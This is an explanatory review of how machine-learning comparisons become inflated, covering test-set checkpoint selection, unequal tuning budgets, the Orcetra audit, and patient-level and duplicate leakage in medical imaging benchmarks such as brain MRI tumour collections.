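Roth's figure for algorithm choice, 0.013, is the least informative of the four. It was the same whether the leaky run had 11 algorithms to choose from, 5, or only 1. The test score of one algorithm picked in advance is right on average, so the rise in the one-algorithm case must come from some other difference between the two runs. Roth argues instead that a single look at the test set is already selection, and that the algorithms' errors are too similar for more candidates to add anything.

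Hassanat and Altarawneh (2026) provide a better test in *EASYCLASSIFIER*. Their program, EasyClassifier, lets researchers compare classifiers without writing code, and they checked whether the scores it recommends reporting are inflated. They took ten public datasets with 149 to 2,523 rows, from fields such as medicine and political science, and split each in half three different ways. On the first half, they compared seven classifiers with default settings by cross-validation. They then trained the winner on all of that half and scored it on the other half, which had played no part in the choice. As in Buturović's study, the reference is the winner's own performance on new cases.

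The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. The winner's cross-validation score was 2.5 points too high on average, compared with 0.7 points for the nested cross-validation score. Nested scores involve no selection leakage, so the 0.7 probably reflects which cases happened to fall in which half, which would affect the winner's score too. If so, choosing the best of seven classifiers inflated the score by about 1.8 points. Adding a preprocessing leak (filling in missing values and scaling before the split) raised the average bias only from 2.5 points to 2.9, in line with the small effects Roth found for preprocessing.

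The inflation varied widely between datasets. On a low birth weight dataset with 183 rows before the split, the winner's cross-validation score was 63.8% and its accuracy on the untouched half was 55.0%. On handwritten digits, both figures were 97.3%. Hassanat and Altarawneh also made a dataset of 300 rows with random labels, so the true balanced accuracy was 50%. The winner's score was 55.6%, and the nested score was 48.8%.

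Ten small datasets are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, and the low birth weight dataset alone accounts for more than a third of the 2.5 points. The benchmark also left out tuning, which could inflate scores further.

### Choosing when to stop

Some researchers still use test scores to choose among checkpoints, the saved versions of a network. *Leveraging Model Soups to Classify Intangible Cultural Heritage Images* (2026), a study of photographs from the Mekong Delta, openly describes doing this. The researchers used validation scores to save 24 checkpoints, ran them all on the test set, and reported the one with the highest F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). They explain that the checkpoint that did best on validation data could do relatively poorly on the test set, with gaps of up to 4 points of accuracy. Such a gap is expected when choosing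 by a noisy validation score. Choosing by test score hides the problem by moving the selection to the test set.

Roth's rise of 0.008 for early stopping is an average over tabular datasets, 76% of which showed an increase. For images, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, trained ResNet-50, a standard deep network, on CIFAR-10 and the 200-class TinyImageNet. They compared the test accuracy of the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy to the best test accuracy at any epoch. With the usual training method, the shortfall was at most 1.8% of the best test accuracy in 95% of runs. On 26 tabular datasets, where the test sets were often much smaller and training ran for up to 20,000 epochs, the corresponding figure was 10.4%.

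These shortfalls combine luck in the best test score with any real weakness of the checkpoint chosen on validation data. That weakness can be large. When Apicella and colleagues chose image checkpoints by validation loss, the shortfall rose from 1.8% to 18.3%. Loss also penalizes confident mistakes, so it can get worse while accuracy is still improving, and this rule often kept a poorer network. A paper that stops one network by validation loss and another by test accuracy would mix the effect of leakage with the effect of different stopping rules.

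*Look Closer* (2026), a study of programs that detect AI-generated images, reports a similar case. One detector scored 68.0 on a test collection called Chameleon with a checkpoint chosen by its scores on a different benchmark, and 71.3 with one chosen by its scores on Chameleon itself. *Look Closer* cautions that the 3.3-point difference may partly reflect real differences between the checkpoints.

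In other fields the effect has been far larger. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, examined programs that detect intruders from records of computer activity. They trained four configurations 40 times each and saved seven checkpoints per run. Taking the last checkpoint instead of the one with the best test score lowered the average result by 0.16 to 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1. To test whether an earlier epoch was better in general, they chose each run's checkpoint from the epoch with the best average test score across the other 39 runs. This gave almost the same result as taking the last checkpoint, so most of the gain came from picking whichever checkpoint happened to score best in each run. The ranking of the four configurations did not change.

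Removing the leak did change the ranking in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, by Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025). They trained four networks to recognize Parkinson's disease from EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, in 81 people. Each round left out one person for testing. In the leaky version, that person's data also determined when training stopped, while the clean version used another person's data for this. DeepConvNet, which scored highest with the leak, fell from a median accuracy of 100% to about 82% without it. ShallowConvNet, the smallest network, fell from 99% to about 88%, which made it the best of the four.

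The drops are this large partly because all the recordings from one person have the same correct label. A network may get nearly all of them right at one epoch and nearly all wrong at another, and the leaky version could pick a favourable epoch separately for each person. When ten folds put several people in each test part, the clean median was still no higher than the leaky score in 21 to 26 of 30 comparisons, depending on the network. Del Pup and colleagues did not calculate statistical significance because the rounds share most of their training data and so are not independent.

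## What happens when the rivals get unequal budgets?

Even with a clean test set, the researchers in the invented paper could mislead readers by trying 200 combinations of hyperparameters for their own network and running its rivals on default settings. Suppose their network and one rival are equally good, so that for each, the true accuracy of random combinations follows a bell curve with a mean of 83% and a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose also that the rival's default settings give 83%. The best of 200 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the validation set is large enough to identify the best combination, their network will therefore have an expected true accuracy of 88.5%, while the rival stays at 83%.

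The same arithmetic inflated results when the scores differed by luck, but here they differ because some settings really are better. The tuned network would keep its 5.5-point lead on new patients, but the rival would have gained just as much from 200 trials.

### The expected best score at each budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to show how a comparison depends on tuning. A researcher runs N random trials of a method and records each validation score. They can then estimate the expected best score for any smaller number of trials without further training.

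If the trials are independent, the chance that all n scores are at most v is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the chance that all of them are below v leaves the chance that the best score is exactly v. The expected best score is therefore

E[best of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the different scores observed, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of all N trials that scored v or less.

Suppose four trials of a steady method score 80, 81, 82 and 83, and four trials of a sensitive one score 60, 70, 80 and 88. With two trials of the sensitive method, the best score is 88 with probability 1 − (3/4)², or 7/16. The probabilities for 80, 70 and 60 are 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so the expected best score is 80.4.

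| Trials (n) | Steady method | Sensitive method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.5 | 74.5 |
| 2 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| 3 | 82.4 | 83.2 |
| 4 | 82.6 | 84.8 |

The steady method is better with one or two trials, and the sensitive method is better with three or more. A paper that reported only the best scores, 83 and 88, would not show that the better choice depends on the number of trials.

Dodge and colleagues found that the ranking of two classifiers depended on the number of tuning trials when they sorted sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than about 10 trials, and a neural network did with more. After 50 trials each, the best scores were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the neural network.

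They also used the curves to estimate how much tuning had gone into earlier results. One paper had proposed a new model for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The new model needed about 20 random trials for its expected score to match its published score, while the simplest baseline needed only 2 to match its own. With larger budgets, all the models scored well above their published results, and the budget affected which model came first. Most papers give readers too little information to check how much tuning each model received. Of 50 papers sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the winning settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

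The curves use validation scores, so part of the rise with more trials is luck. The formula also assumes random search, and does not apply when each trial depends on the results of earlier ones. It gives an expected best score of 84.8 for four trials of the sensitive method, although the researcher ran exactly four and one scored 88, because it allows the same trial to be drawn more than once. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is biased and tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased one that draws n different trials. In the example, the unbiased version gives both methods 82.3 for two trials, which removes the steady method's lead at that budget.

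A follow-up, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), still recommended the original formula because the unbiased one varies more and picked the wrong model more often. With few trials, a crossing may also be due to chance. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) therefore provides exact confidence bands, which show whether there are enough trials to support a conclusion.

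Even without a curve, some unequal comparisons can be informative. Dodge and colleagues point out that if a lightly tuned method beats a heavily tuned one, tuning the winner more would not reverse the result. If the heavily tuned method wins, the reason could be the method, the budget or both.

### The Orcetra audit

Guilin Zhang and Kai Zhao wrote Orcetra, a program that automatically searches for a good model and settings, and compared it with two established tools, FLAML and AutoGluon. They used 513 public datasets, 382 for classification and 131 for regression (predicting a number), and gave each tool a nominal 60 seconds per dataset. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%, with ties on the rest. If Orcetra and FLAML had been equally good, a record this lopsided between them would have had a probability below 10⁻⁴⁵.

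*Winning by Peeking*, published in August 2026, audited this result and concluded that it was largely an artefact. Orcetra scored every candidate on the test set and reported the best score, while its rivals chose models using training data. Orcetra also checked the clock only between candidates, so a slow model started at 59 seconds ran until it finished. Its median time per dataset was 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon, and its longest run took more than 22 minutes.

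The computer was also overloaded, because four datasets ran at once and every model tried to use all 20 processor cores. As a result, FLAML and AutoGluon tested fewer candidates, whereas Orcetra took longer. Zhang and Zhao accidentally showed the size of this effect when they added a feature to Orcetra and repeated the 131 regression tasks. Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91, but the feature never produced a winning model, and Orcetra's scores were identical on 117 of the datasets. The computer had been busier the second time, and AutoGluon's scores had got worse on 88 datasets.

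For the corrected comparison, they chose Orcetra's models on validation data, enforced the deadline from outside the program and gave each tool five cores. They ran the tools on a random subset of the datasets. On 143 of them, Orcetra's win rate fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, with FLAML at 28.0% and AutoGluon at 27.3%. Head to head, Orcetra beat FLAML on 73 datasets to 62 and AutoGluon on 68 to 62, margins that could easily be due to chance.

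On 104 datasets, they also recorded what the same searches would have reported under other rules.

| Rule for choosing Orcetra's model | Orcetra's win rate |
|---|---|
| Best test score | 37.5% |
| Best validation score, same training data | 32.7% |
| Best validation score, then retraining on the validation data too | 40.4% |

Changing only the selection rule lowered the win rate by 4.8 percentage points, or five datasets. On the 79 classification datasets with both scores, choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by an average of 0.27 points, and two thirds of them had no inflation. The σ√(2 ln K) approximation had given an estimate of 1.30 points. Such a small gain can still change the win rate because many of the comparisons were close. In the original run, Orcetra's median lead over its better rival on classification tasks was 0.10 points.

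Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the 25-point fall to unequal computing budgets. They inferred that share by subtracting the effect of the selection rule from the total fall, but the two figures come from different sets of datasets, 143 and 104. The choice of datasets matters, since the final rule gave Orcetra 40.4% on one set and 34.3% on the other. The remainder also includes the effect of anything else that changed between the runs. For example, the corrected searches tried a median of 16 candidates, fewer than the roughly 40 that Zhang and Zhao assume for the original searches, so peeking may have added more than 4.8 points originally.

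An earlier experiment also casts doubt on this explanation. With a 30-second budget and one dataset running at a time, Orcetra and FLAML took almost the same median time (30.0 and 31.3 seconds), yet Orcetra won on 78.4% of the datasets. Unequal time can explain little of that lead, although Orcetra still ran far over budget on some datasets. Peeking, as measured in the corrected run, also seems too weak to explain it. The paper also marks its charts of the corrected run as pending because the run was unfinished. The audit is good evidence that Orcetra's original lead was not real, but weaker evidence about how much each fault contributed.

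Competing classifiers can also have unequal access to the test set. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained eight networks on each of five image and text datasets, with 30 random settings per run. When they tuned one network on test data and its rivals on validation data, 18 of the 40 networks overtook a rival. When they tuned all the networks on test data, only 2 did, and the top network stayed the same on every dataset. A leak that helps every classifier about equally raises their scores but barely changes their ranking.

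### What happened when researchers re-tuned the baselines

In metric learning, papers had claimed that new methods often more than doubled the accuracy of decade-old ones. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* found that many of these comparisons differed in more than the method. A widely cited 2017 paper compared its own method, using ResNet-50, with methods that used an older network, GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet-50 matched a bird photograph to one of the same species 48.7% of the time, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet. A 2019 paper did not mention a training trick in its code that added 2 points. When every method used the same network and had its settings chosen by automatic search and cross-validation, most performed about equally well.

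Medical image segmentation, in which a program outlines organs or tumours on a scan, has a similar history. The standard baseline is nnU-Net, released in 2018, which automatically configures an older network design for each new dataset. *nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared it with newer designs on six datasets, using five-fold cross-validation and the same 40-gigabyte graphics processor (GPU). The table shows some of the results on kidney tumours and abdominal organs. The Dice score measures the overlap with an expert's outline, and 100 is perfect.

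| Network | Dice, kidney tumours | Dice, abdominal organs | Training time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original nnU-Net | 86.0 | 88.6 | 9 |
| nnU-Net, largest new version | 88.7 | 89.7 | 66 |
| MedNeXt (smaller filters) | 88.3 | 89.6 | 68 |
| U-Mamba | 86.2 | 89.1 | 24 |
| U-Mamba without its Mamba layers | 86.0 | 89.0 | 24 |
| SwinUNETR | 81.3 | 83.8 | 15 |
| nnFormer | 75.9 | 81.6 | 8 |

Four transformers, a type of network that first succeeded with text, scored below the original nnU-Net in 22 of 24 comparisons across six datasets. SwinUNETR and nnFormer were among them. U-Mamba's developers had credited its gains to Mamba layers, a newer way of processing sequences, but removing those layers changed the score by at most 0.2 points on any dataset. The gains had come from shortcut connections between layers, which the baseline lacked. The largest nnU-Net scored 2.6 points higher than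 the original on kidney tumours, so a large new network could beat the original by that much through size alone.

MedNeXt, a new design, beat the original nnU-Net on all six datasets. It also beat the largest nnU-Net on four of them, with about the same training time. These results should be read with some caution because Isensee and colleagues, who ran the comparison, also developed nnU-Net. They ran most rivals with automatic or published settings and changed the learning rate only when training failed, so some rivals might have improved with more tuning.

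Later work has widened the comparison. *From Claims to Evidence* (2025) tested the competing types of network in one framework, along with five new designs of its own, and *U-Bench* (2025) compared 100 variants of the U-Net, the design that nnU-Net configures. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, report a baseline problem in their own work. They adapted a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, either by adjusting all its weights or by training a small add-on. In an early run, with one learning rate throughout and only 15 epochs, adjusting all the weights looked clearly worse. With better settings, the two methods scored within 1.3 points of each other on every set of bowel polyp images. They also disclose that the comparison is still unequal, because a third way of adapting the network got its own search for a learning rate and these two did not.

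*Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022) tested published methods on five kinds of images, including medical ones. Only one method consistently beat an ordinary classifier whose settings had been properly tuned. The usual default settings were poor choices for small datasets, so comparing a new method with a classifier left at those defaults gave little evidence that the new method was better.

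Developers of new optimizers, the rules that decide how training changes a network's weights, had claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard optimizer. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten others, changing one setting at a time until the results stopped improving. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and for the largest models they tested, the speedup was about 1.1 times. Changing only the learning rate in one widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, so a poorly tuned baseline could account for all of some claimed gains.

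### What should be equal?

"Equal budgets" can mean several things, and each definition tends to favour certain methods.

| What researchers equalize | What each method gets | Methods that tend to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | The same number of combinations of settings | Those with slow trials or well-known good settings |
| Time | The same hours of computing | Those with fast trials and efficient code |
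| Hardware | The same processor and memory limit | Those that suit that processor |
| Pretraining data | The same starting knowledge, or none | With none, those that learn well from little data |
| Expert effort | The same attention from people of similar skill | Those that these people already know |

A fair comparison doesn't require identical settings, because different methods need different ones. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the optimizer Lion worked best with a weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1.

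Classifiers given the same number of trials can use very different amounts of computing time. In the film-review experiment, one training run took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the neural network. Logistic regression could have finished all 50 of its trials in the time the network needed for two. In *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) therefore argue for equal time. They compared 16 methods on four medical datasets and gave each method the same number of hours on the same type of processor.

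Huang and colleagues also limited the labelled data available for tuning, which is easy to overlook as part of the budget. An earlier benchmark tuned kidney-cell classifiers on 23,640 labelled validation images when the training set had only 80 or 400. A laboratory with that many labelled images would use most of them for training. Huang and colleagues found that tuning still worked with 400 images for training and 400 for validation.

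Equal time favors methods with more efficient code. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with a newer optimizer, Muon, trying 23 combinations of settings for each. After equal amounts of training data, Muon was ahead on two image classifiers and two small language models. After equal time, it was still ahead on the image classifiers, but AdamW was ahead on the language models. Muon processed data less than half as fast as AdamW, partly because the researchers used a basic version of its code, so a faster version could change the result without any change to the method. Muon also needed more tuning. With one random combination, it fell 13.7% short of its own best result on average, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With ten combinations, both were within 1%.

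Hardware can affect which method looks best even when every method runs on the same machine. Semenov and colleagues ranked two other optimizers above Muon in a benchmark done at about the same time as the one by Wen and colleagues. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is that the other team had fewer processors and so used smaller batches (examples processed together), which suit those two optimizers. Memory limits can also exclude a method altogether, as they did with the largest version of one network in the nnU-Net comparison.

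Whether to equalize pretraining depends on the question. Kutlusan and Li compared their adapted network, pretrained on 142 million photographs, with U-Nets that started from random weights. The adapted network had the higher Dice score on all eight datasets not used in training, although two of these datasets came from the same archive as the training images and one repeats images from another. A hospital choosing a tool can reasonably count these scores in the network's favour, since anyone can download the pretrained weights. But the scores do not show that the network's design is better. Isensee and colleagues trained nearly every network from scratch, which isolates the effect of design but removes an advantage that transformers might gain from larger datasets. They accept that their ranking may not hold with more training data or better pretraining.

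Expert effort is the hardest to equalize. Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, asked 31 people to tune the same image classifier on the same type of processor for up to two hours. More experienced people reached higher accuracy (the rank correlation was 0.60), and even experts' results differed by up to 5%. This was a small study of one network and one dataset, but the nnU-Net comparison suggests the same. A rival framework, Auto3DSeg, had won the 2023 kidney tumour competition. When Isensee and colleagues ran it as supplied, its best score on kidney tumours was 81.1, compared with 86.0 for the original nnU-Net. Adjusting it by hand and giving it more computing power improved its results but did not make it competitive.

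Automatic search reduces this problem, but someone still has to choose the ranges to search. For a popular method, those ranges may reflect years of other people's experiments, which aren't included in any count of trials or hours. Dodge and colleagues conclude there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, and ask researchers to report the budget and search ranges for every method so readers can judge the comparison.

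## What has gone wrong in medical imaging?

An MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) scan produces a stack of cross-sections called slices, and neighbouring slices look almost alike. Many researchers treat each slice as a separate image, which turns a study of a few dozen patients into one with thousands of examples. If they then split the images at random, most patients have slices in both the training set and the test set.

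Other features of the field add to the risk of leakage. Labelled scans are expensive and privacy rules limit sharing, so many papers rely on the same few public collections. People copy and merge these collections, often losing the patient identifiers. Researchers then compare several pretrained networks on one of these collections and commonly report accuracies above 95%.

Having many images per patient also makes scores noisier than they would be with the same number of images from different patients. Suppose the 200 test scans in the invented paper came from 20 patients, ten from each, none of whom were in the training set. A network that misreads one scan of a patient will probably misread others. If each patient has m scans, and the results (right or wrong) for two scans of the same patient have a correlation of r, the variance of the score is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for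 independent scans. With r = 0.5, this factor is 5.5, so the standard error rises from 2.5 points to 5.9. The 200 scans are then about as informative as 36 scans from different patients, and the best of twenty scores will be more inflated.

### Splitting brain scans by slice

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how test accuracy changes when slices from one person appear in both training and test data. They trained three networks, two versions of VGG16 and a ResNet-18, to distinguish people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people. They ran nested cross-validation twice on each dataset, once keeping each person's slices together and once dividing the slices at random. Half the people in each dataset were patients, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the range of test accuracy across the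 three networks.

| Dataset | People | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS, Alzheimer's | 200 | 66.0–68.9% | 94.2–99.0% |
| ADNI, Alzheimer's | 200 | 66.5–70.1% | 95.2–96.9% |
| Small samples from OASIS | 34 | 54.3–57.5% | 99.0–99.3% |
| PPMI, Parkinson's | 200 | 46.9–48.2% | 94.0–96.1% |
| Versilia, Parkinson's | 34 | 43.0–53.9% | 92.6–97.8% |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 49.3–53.4% | 93.7–95.9% |

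On the 200 people from OASIS, one version of VGG16 was 94.2% accurate when the slices were split at random and 66.0% accurate when they were split by person. The last row helps explain the difference. Each person received a random label for all of their slices, so the images contained no information about it. A network could still score about 95% by recognizing whose brain a slice came from and repeating the label it had seen in training. In the Parkinson's results, the networks did no better than guessing on new people, so their apparent success came entirely from the leak.

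With fewer people in the dataset, scores on new people fell, but scores with the slices split at random did not. On the samples of 34 people, the networks scored 54–57% on new people and 99% with the random split. A researcher who used the random split would therefore see no sign that the dataset was too small.

This fault has affected published results. Hon and Khan, whose code split the data by slice, reported 96.25% accuracy for a VGG16 on the same 200 people from OASIS. Yagis and colleagues got about 97% with that split and 66% without it. They also note that their own networks fitted the training data almost perfectly in many runs. Better-controlled training might have raised the scores without the slice-level split and narrowed the gap.

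The ranking changed on ADNI, one of the Alzheimer's datasets. A VGG16 came first when the data were split by person (70.1%, against 68.7% for ResNet-18), and ResNet-18 came first when they were split by slice (96.9%, against 95.3% for the VGG16). This could be chance, because 200 people are too few to separate two networks that differ by 1.4 points.

### Eyes, breast tissue, hearts and blood cells

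Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to build three-dimensional images of tissue, and successive slices can be about 18 micrometres apart. In *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022) tested three public OCT collections, including two versions of the Kermany retinal collection. They trained a network called LightOCT 50 times for each method they used to split the data. Both Kermany versions also come with a ready-made split, and they trained the network once on each.

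| Collection | Split by scan or patient | Split by image | Ready-made split |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIIMS, breast tissue | 93.5% | 97.8% | – |
| Srinivasan, retina | 60.3% | 89.9% | – |
| Kermany, retina, version 2 | 66.9% | 77.0% | 91.1% |
| Kermany, retina, version 3 | 67.1% | 73.8% | 70.4% |

The Srinivasan result varied most from run to run, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points without leakage and 2.9 with it, but the 30-point difference is far larger than either. Leakage raised the score on the breast images by only about 4 points. Tampu and colleagues suggest that this task is easier, since the network only had to tell cancer from normal tissue and was already right 93.5% of the time on new patients.

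Version 2 of the Kermany collection shows how a fault in a dataset can spread. Its ready-made training and test sets overlap by 92%, including identical images, and researchers who used them as supplied reported accuracies of 95.6% and 99.1%. The collection had been downloaded more than 14,500 times. Overlap does not explain every high score, because other papers report accuracies of 96% or more on version 3, whose ready-made split has no such overlap. Tampu and colleagues got 70.4% on that split with the same network design and training method as one of those papers, and the reason for the gap is unclear.

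Heart scans gave an even larger difference. In *More slices, less truth*, Glavaški and Velicki (2022) used MRI scans of 45 people in three heart disease groups and one healthy group. A ResNet-50 misclassified 2.1% of images when they tested it on a random tenth of the images, and 46.8% when they tested it on people who were not in the training data. When they trained it to identify which of the 45 people an image came from, its error rate was 1.5%, slightly lower than the 2.1% for classifying disease.

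The 46.8% figure is rough because that test set contained one person from each group. Glavaški and Velicki also compared nine pretrained networks on images of two people, one healthy and one with a thickened heart muscle. The error rates ranged from 14% to 53% without data augmentation (random changes to the training images), and from 30% to 54% with it. The percentages imply a test set of 149 images, but a ranking based on two people is weak evidence of which network would do best on a third. Glavaški and Velicki ran the comparison only to check that the problem was not peculiar to ResNet-50, and did not present it as a ranking.

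The effect was smaller for leukaemia cells. Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, used 10,661 images of blood cells from 73 people. Albzour trained two classifiers on features from a pretrained network, without changing the network itself. Splitting by image instead of by person raised the AUC from 0.880 to 0.920 for one and from 0.878 to 0.916 for the other. The rise was 0.039 for both before rounding, so their order stayed the same. Networks trained directly on the images could learn more about individual people, so their AUC might rise more, but Albzour did not test this.

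The two classifiers had much lower AUCs, 0.744 and 0.781, on images from 28 other people in a separate part of the same public collection. Even a clean split within one dataset can therefore overstate performance elsewhere. A large number of images may also reveal little when they come from so few people. When Albzour treated the 1,867 images as independent, the difference between the best and worst of five classifiers had a p-value of about 10⁻⁷¹. When Albzour resampled people instead of images, the 95% intervals for the AUCs of the best and worst classifiers overlapped, at 0.77 to 0.93 and 0.47 to 0.80.

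### How the brain-tumour collections were merged

Much of the research on classifying brain tumours uses images from the Cheng collection on figshare, a site for sharing research data. The collection has 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, covers three types of tumour, and includes a patient identifier for every slice. A later collection, SARTAJ, contains many of the same slices. The most widely used collection, which Nickparvar curates on the data-science site Kaggle, merges the Cheng images with SARTAJ and scans without tumours from Br35H. This merged collection has no patient identifiers.

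In February 2026, Nickparvar released a second version with 5,600 training images and 1,600 test images, and stated that it contained no duplicates and no overlap between the two sets. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, found that 1,269 of the test images (79%) had a copy in the training set. Most of the copies were mirrored or rotated, so ordinary duplicate detection missed them. By matching images to the Cheng collection, they also recovered the patient identifiers for 917 test images, and 915 of these came from patients who also had images in the training set. Only 87 test images had no detected copy or shared patient in the training set.

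A second collection is not necessarily an independent test, because it may share images with the first. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, found 82.9% of SARTAJ's 3,264 images in the Nickparvar collection, and removing them left 559. A researcher who trains on the Nickparvar collection and reports "external validation" on SARTAJ is therefore testing mostly on training images. Within SARTAJ itself, 22.3% of the test images are byte-for-byte identical to a training image.

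### How much shared patients add to the scores

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, went back to the original Cheng collection and found no exact duplicates. They trained four pretrained networks with two five-fold splits. One kept each patient's slices in the same fold, and the other divided them among the folds, with the same number of images of each tumour type in each fold. They used the network from the last epoch, so test scores could not influence when training stopped. The table gives balanced accuracy, with 95% intervals that allow for the number of patients.

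| Network | Split by patient | Split by image | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.9% | 98.2% | 4.3 (2.4–6.7) |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.5% | 97.1% | 4.6 (2.8–6.9) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.5% | 96.7% | 4.2 (2.4–6.3) |
| DenseNet121 | 94.6% | 97.7% | 3.2 (1.4–5.3) |

DenseNet121 ranked first when the training and test sets shared no patients, and ResNet50 ranked first when patients were not kept separate. The difference between the two networks was within the margin of error both times, and the reversal did not recur with three new splits or two new training seeds, so it would have been a mistake to conclude from the first result alone that leakage reversed the ranking. Leakage did inflate scores again in the repeated runs, by 3.1 to 4.7 points.

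The two splits also put different images in each test fold, which could affect the scores. In another experiment, Li and Oluwadare therefore kept the test images fixed and added other slices of the test patients to the training data. For comparison, they added the same number of slices from different patients with the same type of tumour. Slices of the test patients raised ResNet50's balanced accuracy by 5.9 points more than the comparison slices did in one fold (95% interval 2.6 to 10.4), but by only 0.2 points more in another (−1.3 to 1.5). For DenseNet121, the differences were 4.5 and 1.9 points. Only the first of these four results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Slices from one patient also tend to share a scanner, so the experiment can't show whether the networks recognized the patient or the scanner.

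Duong and colleagues found a leak that affected some models more than others. Several papers had claimed that adding a quantum circuit to a classifier helps it recognize brain tumours. Duong and colleagues tested this by simulating a six-qubit circuit and using it as a small layer in a classifier. The control version replaced the circuit with an ordinary layer of the same width. Both versions used features from pretrained networks with fixed weights. A separate validation set determined when training stopped, so any inflation came from overlap rather than from choosing an epoch by its test score.

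They trained the same models on the Nickparvar images with two splits. The earlier split kept together only the copies that their first duplicate detector had found. The later one also kept together mirrored and rotated copies and all images known to come from the same patient. With the later split, accuracy fell by 3.3 to 7.8 points, and the quantum version generally lost the most. It trailed the control by 4.4 points with the earlier split and by 6.0 (95% interval 5.2 to 6.8) with the later one, so the leak had hidden part of the gap.

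The leak hid more of the difference between two networks trained from scratch. The network with a quantum layer lost 5.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 7.8), while its control changed by 0.2 (−2.7 to 2.8). The control finished 8.3 points ahead, which implies a lead of about 3 points under the earlier split. When the team instead fine-tuned a pretrained network, the losses were almost equal, at 3.3 to 3.6 points.

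Overlap probably caused these losses. They were largest for images with a copy in the earlier training folds, and smaller but still clear for most models on images that shared only a patient with those folds. For the 750 images with no known link, the change was small and went in both directions. A purely random split might add more than 3 to 8 points, because the earlier split had already kept many of the copies together.

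In these experiments, the evidence that overlap changes the gaps between classifiers is stronger than the evidence that it changes which one comes first. It is also hard to predict which classifier will gain most. In Roth's experiments on tabular data, duplicates helped flexible classifiers more than simple ones, but here the six-qubit layer gained most even though it can represent only a narrow range of functions. This may be partly because a weak classifier has more mistakes for a leak to correct, but the control trained from scratch was also weak and gained nothing.

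In another experiment, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) changed only the training images. Their paper, *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance*, used BRISC2025, a collection of 6,000 brain-tumour images drawn from several public sources. They kept the same 995 test images throughout and replaced about 1,140 of the roughly 3,000 training images in each fold with near-copies of test images. The near-copies matched the images they replaced in tumour type and slice direction. Over five seeds, accuracy was 2.6 points higher with the near-copies (95% interval 2.1 to 3.2). For meningioma, the tumour type that the network missed most often, the share of cases it found rose by 7.5 points (5.9 to 9.1), so the effect on one class can be much larger than the effect on the overall score.

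The 2.6 points should not be subtracted from published scores on BRISC2025, because near-copies made up about 38% of the training images in the altered version, compared with 24% in the original collection. But the team's method for finding related images detected only 5.8% of same-patient pairs in another dataset with known patient identities, so even the cleaned training data may share many patients with the test set.

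### Why deleting duplicates is not enough

Vangala and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that memorized images were not responsible for their networks' high scores. They trained nine networks on the Nickparvar training set and scored each one twice, first on all 1,600 test images and then without the 460 they had identified as copies of training images. If copies inflate scores, deleting them should lower accuracy. Instead, average balanced accuracy rose by 0.9 points, and for the six best networks it changed by 0.3 points or less.

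The audit by Duong and colleagues suggests a different explanation. Vangala and colleagues compared images only in their original orientation, so they would have missed mirrored and rotated copies, and deleting copies leaves other slices of the same patients in place. If 1,513 of the 1,600 test images have some link to the training set, then deleting 460 leaves at least 1,053 linked images among the remaining 1,140, or 92%. The experiment therefore compared one leaky test set with another. (This assumes that both teams used the same release. Vangala and colleagues give the total size of the older one, but their split of 5,600 and 1,600 matches the newer.)

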